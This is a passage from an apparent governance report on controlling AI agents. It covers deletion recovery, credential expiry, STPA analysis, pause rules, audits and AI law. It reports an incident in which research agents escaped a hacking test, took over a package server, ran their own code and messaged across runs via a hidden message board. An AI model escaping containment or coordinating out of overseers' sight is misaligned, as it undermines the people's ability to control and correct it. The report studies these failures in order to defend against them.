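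Fair ranking does badly on almost every criterion. A single ranking rarely reveals unfairness, though an auditor might notice over three months that small suppliers made the best offer in 20% of cases and got 5% of the orders. People also disagree about what fairness requires, and the company can correct a ranking before the next purchase. The company could invent an exact rule, such as giving every supplier at least a tenth of the orders, but that would replace fairness with something easier to measure, a kind of narrowing Koch warns against. Part of the requirement belongs at design time, since an agent can't favour suppliers from one country if it never learns where they are based.

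### Expiring credentials and recoverable deletions

Koch's example leaves out two requirements that would have mattered at the furniture shop and at PocketOS. The agent's credential must expire after ninety days unless someone renews it, and the company must be able to restore anything the agent deletes for at least thirty days afterwards. Koch gives only overall ratings, but one can apply each criterion separately. A "yes" in this table favours a runtime check.

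| Criterion | EUR 5,000 approval | Fair ranking | Credential expiry | Recoverable deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm must be prevented beforehand | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Facts observable beforehand | Yes | No | Yes | No, unless someone has tested the backup |
| Exact rule | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Little judgement needed | Yes | No | Yes for the date, no for the renewal | Yes |
| Mistakes hard to undo | Mostly | No | Sometimes | Yes |
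| Clear evidence | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, if restore tests leave a record |

A database can enforce credential expiry at runtime simply by comparing two dates, but only if the credential has an expiry date, and at the furniture shop nobody had set one. The more important control is therefore a design-time default that makes the credential service refuse to issue a credential without an expiry date and a named owner. Renewal is a governance decision, because someone has to judge whether the agent still needs the access. The owner also needs a warning before the credential expires, or the agent may stop ordering in the middle of a busy week.

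A rule that agents may make only recoverable deletions meets five of the criteria, but it is still a poor rule to enforce at runtime alone. When the agent asks to delete a record, the software would have to confirm that a usable copy exists elsewhere, and a setting that reads "backup on" doesn't establish that. Koch's text is stricter than the list of criteria, because it treats a rule as a strong candidate for runtime enforcement only if the event is observable beforehand. A reviewer who only counted the criteria met would therefore make the wrong choice, since one clear "no" on observability should outweigh the rest.

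Changing the design can also change the scores. If the company can undo any deletion within thirty days, it no longer has to prevent every bad one, so a runtime check on deletions matters much less.

### Designing for recovery

Public documents about agents contain little on recovery. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 research papers, technical documents and similar sources. Monitoring traces were clearly visible in 37 of them and recovery in only 2. Shi and DiFranzo chose sources rich in technical detail, and a company may have recovery measures it doesn't describe, so these figures don't show how many agents lack them. The figures do suggest that a team copying published designs will find much more help with monitoring than with recovery.

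Four controls cover most of the deletions described earlier. The first is delayed deletion. When the agent deletes a record, the system hides it immediately but keeps it for thirty days, after which a separate job removes it permanently. The agent's credential must not allow it to run that job or shorten the delay. The delay also has to apply to every route for deleting data, which it didn't at Railway. A delay on deleting whole volumes doesn't help if the agent empties the tables inside one or overwrites a supplier's bank details, so the database should also keep earlier versions of each record.

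Backups protect against an agent only if its credential can't reach them. A separate account can copy the data out each night, using a credential stored where no agent can read it. The interval between copies limits how much work the company can lose, and the time it keeps each copy limits how late it can discover a problem and still restore clean data. If an agent begins corrupting bank details and nobody notices for forty days, every copy from the last thirty days will contain the damage.

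Test and production environments need separate credentials. At PocketOS, an agent working in staging could read a token that also worked in production. To check the separation, an engineer can collect every credential in the test environment and confirm that production rejects a harmless request made with each one.

A restore drill shows whether the other arrangements work. The team should assume that the live database, its volume and the account that owns them are gone. It then rebuilds the system from what remains, looks for the most recent records and notes how long this takes. A drill like this would have revealed that PocketOS's backups depended on the volume they were meant to protect.

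None of these controls can recall an order that a supplier has received or an address that a stranger has read. Shi and DiFranzo give a similar example, in which a rollback restores a code repository but a message the agent sent remains public. For such actions, the company has to intervene earlier, with an approval gate or a short delay before anything leaves the company.

### Tracing one bad order to a management decision

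*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) into four steps: define the losses and hazards, draw the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, and explain how each could happen. Suppose an analyst applies STPA to the procurement agent.

The first step starts with a loss, such as paying for goods that never arrive. A hazard is a state of the whole system that leads to a loss in the worst case. In this example, the hazard is that the company is committed to paying a supplier that can't deliver. Reversing the hazard gives the constraint that the company must not commit to paying such a supplier. The constraint doesn't specify how to achieve this, so that the team doesn't settle on a familiar fix too early.

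Next the analyst draws a diagram of who controls whom, with instructions running down and information running back up. The head of purchasing directs the purchasing team, the team maintains the list of approved suppliers, and the agent places orders with suppliers on the list. The analyst also includes the accounts team, because it is the first to hear when a supplier gets into financial trouble.

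The third step takes one action, sending a purchase order, and asks how it could be unsafe. There are four ways:

- The agent doesn't send an order when a vital part is about to run out.
- The agent sends an order while the supplier is insolvent.
- The agent sends the right order at the wrong time, such as after the quote has expired.
- The action stops too soon or goes on too long. This applies only to continuing actions, such as a standing monthly order that outlasts its contract.

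Leveson and Thomas write each unsafe action in five parts. For the order to the insolvent supplier, these are the source (the agent), the type (provides), the action (a purchase order), the context (while the supplier is insolvent) and the link to the hazard. The context has to be the real state of the world. "When the agent wrongly believes the supplier is solvent" would be a cause, and causes belong to the fourth step.

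In that step, the analyst asks why the agent would send the order. The agent had checked the approved list, and the supplier was still on it. The notice of the supplier's insolvency went to the accounts team, which couldn't edit the list, and never reached the purchasing team, which could. Leveson and Thomas mention both kinds of gap, where people get information they can't act on or act without information they need, and note that drawing the diagram is sometimes enough to reveal them.

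The analyst can then treat the managers' decisions in the same way. The purchasing team used to review the list every month. The head of purchasing ended the reviews when the agent went live, because the agent was supposed to save staff time. Stopping the reviews while the agent relied on the list was also an unsafe control action. It happened because the head received a weekly count of completed orders but nothing about the age of the list. The technical repair is to let an insolvency notice suspend the supplier automatically, and the managerial repair is to make a named person responsible for the list and report its age alongside the order count.

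### What the two methods find

Koch's first requirement covers the same action but would have missed this failure. The software would check the supplier's ID, find it on the approved list and correctly allow the order. Koch's fields include an owner, so a reviewer would have written down a name, but nothing in the method prompts the reviewer to ask how the owner would learn that the list was wrong. STPA also covers harmful inaction, such as failing to order a part. A company that starts from a list of forbidden actions is unlikely to notice that kind of failure.

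An STPA constraint doesn't specify where it should be enforced. "The company must not commit to paying a supplier that can't deliver" could lead to a runtime check, a monthly review or a contract that allows cancellation. It therefore makes sense to use STPA first to find the requirements, and then Koch's method to decide where to enforce them.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong et al., 2026) shows how some STPA results can become runtime rules. In its example, a user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, which clashes with a work meeting. A calendar agent moves the meeting and mentions the appointment in its email to colleagues. To prevent this loss of privacy, one rule forbids emails containing event details that are private to someone other than the recipient. A second rule requires the agent to email every attendee immediately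 after each change to an event, because late notice also harms attendees.

Software outside the agent would sort tool calls into those it always blocks, those it requires, those it allows and those a user has to confirm. The privacy rule depends on labels that mark each piece of data as private or public, which today's tools don't reliably supply. Doshi and colleagues tested the rules in a formal model, where a program searched every sequence of steps up to a set length and found no violation. They hadn't yet built the system, so the result shows that the rules are consistent, but not that real tools would label their data correctly. The case of the insolvent supplier would need a different fix, because labeling tool calls wouldn't get the accounts team to contact purchasing.

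### Starting from a catalogue

A small team without the time or training for STPA can instead use the ready-made list in the Agentic Risk and Capability Framework, from Singapore's government technology agency. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) links each risk to a component of the agent (such as its model or tools), to the system's design (such as its access controls) or to a capability (such as running code or making transactions). The draft catalogue contains 46 risks and 88 controls in three levels of priority. A team selects the risks that apply to its agent, scores each from 1 to 5 for impact and likelihood, and adopts the controls for those above a threshold.

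For a hypothetical research assistant that searches the web, 38 risks applied, 10 of them passed the threshold, and those 10 called for 17 controls. For a hypothetical coding agent, 25 of 48 risks passed. Khoo and colleagues presumably worked from a different version of the catalogue, because the coding agent example counts more risks than the catalogue now contains and the research assistant example cites risk numbers above 46.

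The catalogue is a quick source of sensible ideas for a procurement agent, such as letting the agent only propose a transaction and having separate software carry it out. It recommends guarding against accidental deletion by withholding write access unless the agent strictly needs it, requiring approval for destructive changes, and keeping old versions or delaying deletion. Only the last of these has top priority, which fits the case for recovery because a delay, unlike approval, works even if nobody is paying attention.

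But a team that relies on a catalogue tends to miss whatever its compilers left out. None of the 88 controls sets an expiry date for credentials or calls for a restore drill. The choice of controls also depends heavily on the threshold. Khoo and colleagues give the coding agent's risk of deleting data a 3 for impact and a 4 for likelihood, and the imaginary company's threshold is 3 for both. If the company had required a 4 for impact, it would have excluded the deletion risk and its controls.

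### How far to trust the analysis

Koch calls the rubric's criteria heuristic and leaves their validation to later work. Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that their Singapore framework has not been evaluated empirically either. Koch's criteria also overlap. A harm that is hard to undo usually has to be prevented, and an exact rule usually needs little judgement, so six favourable scores may amount to only four separate reasons.

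Reviewers may also disagree. One might call "only the systems it needs" an exact rule because someone can list the systems, while another might call it vague because people will argue over the list. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol that lets agents make payments, tested a different rubric. Eight people rated threats after two practice examples, and their ratings matched the original rater's severity band in 111 of 120 cases. But they answered 21 narrow questions about each threat, and the researchers calculated the band from the answers. Koch's reviewers have six broad criteria and choose the layer themselves, so they would probably agree less often.

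STPA has a longer record, though much of the praise comes from its developers. Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison it found all the accident scenarios that older methods found, and many more, at much lower cost. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) only partly supports this. In that experiment, 21 students at the University of Stuttgart applied STPA and two older methods to safety-critical software, and STPA was the most effective but took the longest. The students were beginners, so experienced analysts might be faster.

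A fairer test would compare the predicted causes with what later goes wrong over a system's lifetime, as *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) suggests. A rough comparison is possible for *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, June 2026), which applied STPA and two related methods to a coding agent inside a generic AI company reconstructed from public documents. One of the unsafe actions it identified was a command to stop the agent that comes too late, for example because the company's decision procedure is slow. The following month, OpenAI's staff took more than five hours to begin stopping their agents after an alert. The match is striking, but it is weak evidence because an analysis that lists dozens of possible problems will probably match something in the next accident.

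Carlucci and colleagues accept that other analysts would plausibly draw a different control structure and find different hazards. They decline to rank the hazards, because the public record has no data on how often each occurs. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) proposes a more formal way to write the scenarios so that reviewers can look for gaps. That could make two analyses easier to compare, but it wouldn't show how often each hazard occurs.

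### Checking the design after the review

Even a perfect review covers the system only as it was on the day of the review. Carlucci and colleagues describe how an organisation can drift afterwards, as staff grant exceptions to permissions, remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and leave review requirements unchanged while the amount of work grows. Each change is reasonable, but they all respond to the same pressure for speed, so several safeguards weaken together. A new model can create a gap in monitoring immediately if the monitor is still tuned to the old one. Chen and colleagues treat maintenance as a separate stage because tools and interfaces also keep changing after release.

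In one fatal example from aviation, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002. The system's safety depended on several assumptions about people, which Leveson and Thomas list. Two air traffic controllers were supposed to be on duty, but for some time the centre had not been doing this at night. Airlines were supposed to train pilots to obey the onboard collision warning if it conflicted with the controller's instruction, but one airline hadn't been doing so. Checking either assumption could have revealed the weakness before the collision. Leveson and Thomas therefore recommend writing down the assumptions behind a design and continuing to test them.

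For an agent, software can do much of this testing. A script could run every morning and check that:

- the agent's credential allows only the actions on the approved list, and has an expiry date and an owner who still works there;
- the thirty-day delay on deletions is switched on for every route;
- the agent's credential fails when the script tries it on the backup account;
- the last successful restore drill was less than ninety days ago;
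- someone has reviewed the list of approved suppliers in the past month.

A daily check of settings is the best reply to the objection that permissions change after the annual review. If someone adds a permission at a random time, the annual review will find it after six months on average, while a daily check will find it after about twelve hours. The check also meets Koch's criteria well, because the settings are observable and the rules are exact. Because it reads settings instead of behaviour, it can find a class 1 cause before the agent does anything unusual. For the most serious actions, the company can run the check right before the action and block the action if the check fails.

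The script can test only what somebody thought to write down. It can confirm that a person reviewed the supplier list, but not that the person paid attention. It needs access to security settings, so its credential should allow it to read them and nothing more. It can also stop working unnoticed, like the 67 checks that Wu found running on empty strings. Once a month, someone should plant a fault, such as a harmless test credential with no expiry date, and see whether the script reports it.

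## Organisational controls, audits and law

A script that checks an agent's settings every morning is useful only if somebody reads the results and has the authority to fix any problems. Organisational controls assign that work and authority. They mainly address both causes that leave nothing unusual in a trace, such as a credential with no owner (class 1), and alerts that nobody acts on (class 4).

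### Owners, reviews and drills

| Control | Failure it addresses | A way to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of agents, each with a named owner | Nobody knows that a credential exists, or whose job it is to fix it | Count the credentials in use that are missing from the inventory |
| Review when permissions change | Small additions build up into access that nobody would have granted at once | Ask the owner what the agent can do, and compare the answer with its credentials |
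| Near-miss reporting without blame | A warning stays with the people who saw it | Look in the logs for near misses that nobody reported |
| Decision right to stop a run | Staff understand an alert but doubt that they may act | Ask the night shift who may stop the agent |
| Drills | Stopping an agent takes longer than anyone expected | Stage an alert and time the response |
| Independent audit | The company misjudges its own controls | Plant a fault and see whether the auditor finds it |

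At the furniture shop, an inventory would have given the agent's credential an owner, who would have received the renewal notice. INFORMS's *The Agentic Governance Gap* (2026), an opinion column, argues that companies often can't list all the agents they run, but it gives no data on how many companies this affects.

Companies usually give each piece of software an owner, which can leave the handovers between teams uncovered. Iyer (2026), in *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams*, uses Australia's Robodebt scheme as an example. An automated system treated rough averages of people's income as exact, which led to about A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts. Robodebt didn't use an AI model, but one team's software can treat a guess from another team's agent as exact in the same way. Iyer recommends a named owner for each handover. The argument comes from scoring imaginary teams, and its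 main result disappears if teams already have these owners. It is a good reason for a company to check its own handovers, but it doesn't show how many companies have the problem.

A review of a new permission should cover everything the agent can do, because two permissions that each make sense can be dangerous together, such as reading every customer's record and sending email to any address. A new model version should also prompt a review because, as Iyer points out, a provider can change a model's behaviour without announcing it.

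The company whose agents deleted two scratch tables could have learned from near-miss reports, with little harm done, that three developers had turned approvals off. But the developers would have had to report their own shortcut, which few people do if they expect punishment.

INFORMS describes documented kill switches that nobody has used under realistic conditions, and recommends drills that measure how long it takes to stop an agent. A drill at OpenAI might have shown before July that staff couldn't find every copy of a model they wanted to stop.

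### OpenAI's new response rules

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI changed its monitoring so that a monitor pages the safety, security and research teams when it detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary. If the teams can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning runs and evaluations that give tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as running the monitored models.

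Other changes were still plans when OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August. The company will list the behaviours that staff must escalate, such as attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents or runs, and set a response for each level of severity. It will also clarify who decides whether to pause a run, isolate a system, notify outsiders or approve a restart.

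The run on 27 June continued because nobody decided to stop it. Under the new 30-minute rule, a run stops unless staff can show that the alert is false.

Read strictly, the rule would not have applied that day, because the alert came from a network security tool and OpenAI applies the rule to the monitors that read agents' reasoning. But the planned list of triggers would have covered the case, because responders found agents from separate runs exchanging messages. If both the rule and the list had applied, the responders could hardly have called the alert false, since they had confirmed that the scanning was real. They would have had to pause the run within half an hour.

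By then agents had controlled the package server for most of a day. But a pause would probably have prevented the first confirmed case of agents running their own code through its plugins, on 29 June, and the server crash on 4 July. OpenAI's leaders might also have learned about the message board ten days before the restart on 7 July.

The term "false positive" could have let a responder dismiss the alert as expected behaviour, because ExploitGym agents are supposed to hack. To prevent this, the list of triggers has to define the limits of the test, for example by including any scan of machines outside it.

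A pause alone might only have delayed the break-in, since the pause in early July did not fix the server's unknown flaws or change what the research model had learned in training. The right to approve a restart therefore matters as much as the right to stop. Whoever approves the restart needs a condition to check, such as a confirmed explanation of how the agents got out.

The rule will also stop harmless work. If OpenAI got 30 severe alerts a month, 29 of them false, and responders cleared 20 of the false ones in time, they would pause nine harmless runs and one dangerous one. Researchers whose runs are repeatedly paused may ask for a narrower definition of "severe", and each harmless pause will make that request look more reasonable, as happened with the shuttle's seals. Neither OpenAI document gives the number of severe alerts or pauses.

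OpenAI has shown that it can tolerate interruptions to training. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold in mid-August. But its leaders made those decisions after a public scandal, and an engineer paged at three in the morning about somebody else's experiment faces a harder decision.

### What surgical checklists achieved

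Hospitals have tried written safety rules on a large scale, and researchers have measured the results. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, such as confirming the patient's identity and counting the instruments. The team goes through them aloud at three points during an operation.

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared 3,733 patients treated before the checklist with 3,955 treated after it, at eight hospitals in eight countries. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11% to 7%.

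*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) found a much smaller effect. Across more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals, the adjusted risk of death went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio was 0.80 to 1.03, so the true effect could be a fall of up to a fifth or no fall at all, but probably not the near-halving that Haynes and colleagues reported.

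Some of the conflict may come from the earlier study's design. It had no comparison group, so other improvements during the same period could explain part of the fall. Its hospitals also had higher death rates to begin with, which left more room to improve.

Another explanation is that many Ontario teams completed the form without doing the checks. The hospitals reported very high compliance, but such reports can be badly wrong. For *Implementing a surgical checklist*, Levy, Senter and colleagues (2012) watched 142 operations at a children's hospital that had recorded 100% compliance with the checks required before the first cut. On average, teams carried out 4 of these 13 checks, and no team carried out all of them.

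A randomised study suggests that the checklist can help when teams actually use it. *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2015) describes introducing it in a random order across surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, but this difference wasn't statistically significant.

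A pause rule could fail in the same way as a checklist. If responders mark most alerts as false just before the deadline, the records will show full compliance even though nobody has investigated them. A company can detect this by checking a sample of dismissed alerts against the agent's traces, but not from the compliance rate alone.

### What aviation learned from near misses

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. About six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same kind of clearance and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's. At OpenAI, news of the message board likewise didn't reach the leaders who handled the July outage.

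The US aviation regulator, the FAA, responded by funding the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976. NASA runs it, because pilots were unlikely to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA removes names from the reports, publishes them in a database and sends out alerts about hazards. The FAA generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents, so pilots can still be held accountable for those.

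The system has received more than two million reports, which have revealed hazards such as confusing charts and similar flight numbers. It is much harder to establish how many accidents it has prevented. Flying became far safer over the same decades, but aircraft, training and cockpit warnings improved too, and there was no comparison group of airlines without the system. NASA also cautions that the reports are voluntary, so the number of reports about a problem doesn't show how often it happens.

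A rise in reports can be a good sign. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Amy Edmondson found that hospital units with better leadership and teamwork had higher rates of detected drug errors, apparently because nurses there were more willing to talk about them. A company that rewards teams for having few agent incidents may therefore get fewer reports but just as many incidents.

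With agents, the person who needs protection is usually whoever issued the broad credential or turned off the approvals. A company could copy NASA's role by sending reports to someone outside the reporter's chain of command. Sharing reports between companies would be harder, because a report about one firm's weakness could help an attacker or a competitor.

### What the law requires in December 2026

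Most new AI rules apply to the companies that build the most capable models. The EU's AI Act is the main exception.

| Measure | Main duties | When it applies | A developer's internal use | Ordinary companies that use agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Quality management, human oversight, incident reports | Mostly from December 2027 | Only if the use is high-risk | Yes, for high-risk uses |
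| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Risk assessment, security, incident reports | Since August 2025 | Partly | No |
| California's SB 53 | Published safety framework, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Since January 2026 | Yes | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Published safety framework, incident reports | From 1 January 2027 | As far as the framework covers it | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Annual independent audit | In force from the start of 2027, audits from 2028 | As far as the audit covers it | No |
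| White House Accord (voluntary) | Internal safety team, outside auditor | By 31 December 2026 | Probably | No |

The EU's high-risk category includes systems that screen job applicants or assess people for credit. It would not include the furniture shop's email agent or the coding agent at PocketOS. The provider of a high-risk system must have a quality management system that sets out who is responsible for what. A company that builds a high-risk system for its own use counts as a provider. Providers must also report serious incidents, normally within 15 days and sooner after a death.

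A company that uses a high-risk system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The authority requirement would rule out relying on a night-shift worker who understands an alert but isn't allowed to revoke a credential. The company must also report serious incidents and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Those logs would help investigators, and Ezell and colleagues want companies that deploy agents, as well as developers, to retain such records. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postpones most of them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

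The Act's duties on general-purpose models apply to companies such as OpenAI, but the Act excludes research and testing on a model before its release, so it is doubtful how far those duties would have covered the unreleased model behind most of the July break-in.

California's law requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, and to regularly send the state a summary of their assessments. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Few near misses have to be reported, because the definition of such an incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The break-in might qualify,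 but the discovery of a message board on 27 June almost certainly would not.

New York's law uses the same revenue threshold and shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. The fine for a first violation can reach $1 million, at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue, so publicity may deter more than the fine. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

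The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, from September 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments that, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), includes a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month after that deadline, so the first auditors may start work before anyone has agreed what they should measure.

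Older laws apply to the furniture shop more directly than any of these measures. If it operates in the EU, data protection law requires it to secure customers' records and would normally require it to report the leaked address to a regulator within 72 hours of learning about the leak. Companies can also be liable for what their software tells people. Iyer cites the Canadian case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which a tribunal held the airline responsible for a refund policy that its chatbot had invented. The airline had argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity". These laws give a company a reason to control its agents, but they don't require an inventory of agents or a drill.

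### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. They also can't show whether a company's monitors cover all its agents or how its staff respond to an alert. Apollo Research has an interest in this conclusion because it tests models for deceptive behaviour and wants to do embedded evaluation, but the argument seems right.

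In October 2026, Anthropic gave six people from METR what it calls employee-like access. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

The first results show both the value of this access and its limits. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. A company that controlled the conclusions would probably have removed that second finding. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can't check much of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions.

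OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to subvert their developers' controls. METR will study misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce will review the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models' inner workings.

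Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of one of these projects. The project lasts six weeks from early December, and Transluce takes no payment. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask Transluce to redact non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although the most serious incident so far came mainly from such a model. The full findings go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused.

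Critics compare these terms with the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators in September. Transluce says its own access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's promise.

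The limits on conversations matter most for investigating organisational failures. To learn why on-call staff let the run continue on 27 June, an evaluator would want to read their messages and interview them. Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, don't allow it to publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can disclose the refusal. As the companies describe them, none of the four projects is mainly about how staff respond to alerts, so the programme could meet its goals without answering that question.

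Some restrictions on evaluators are reasonable. Anthropic and OpenAI hold information that could help attackers or competitors, and an evaluator who publishes an unfixed security flaw may cause the harm that the evaluation was meant to prevent. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. This is normal in computer security, where researchers and the company usually agree on a deadline so that the company can't delay publication indefinitely.

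### Whether audits reward paperwork

The accounting scholar Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors often examine an organisation's system of controls instead of the work itself. Organisations then get better at producing records that auditors can check. A company with AI agents could pass such an audit with a complete inventory, a signed response plan and a log of quarterly reviews, even if the reviewers approved every permission without looking at it. The audit might also do harm if preparing the documents takes engineers away from narrowing the agents' credentials.

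Auditors can avoid much of this by testing controls directly. They can try an agent's credential on the backup account, restore last night's copy, or page the on-call team without warning. According to an OpenAI statement that Mowshowitz quotes, METR recently helped stress-test the company's monitors, and OpenAI and METR have preliminarily agreed on another assessment of the monitors. Reviewing the monitoring policy alone wouldn't show whether an agent can get past them.

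Who chooses and pays the auditor also matters. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories normally hired their own pollution auditors. Those auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and their factories reduced pollution.

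Emissions are easier to measure than how well a company responds to an alert, so the result may not carry over fully. But it shows that an audit's effect depends on how it is set up, and AI companies still choose most of their own evaluators. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and thinks Goodfire's project looks much like contract work. Transluce has refused payment, which removes one conflict of interest, but OpenAI still controls access. Illinois has until 2028 to decide how its audits will work in practice, and it could test random assignment on some of the first ones if the law allows.
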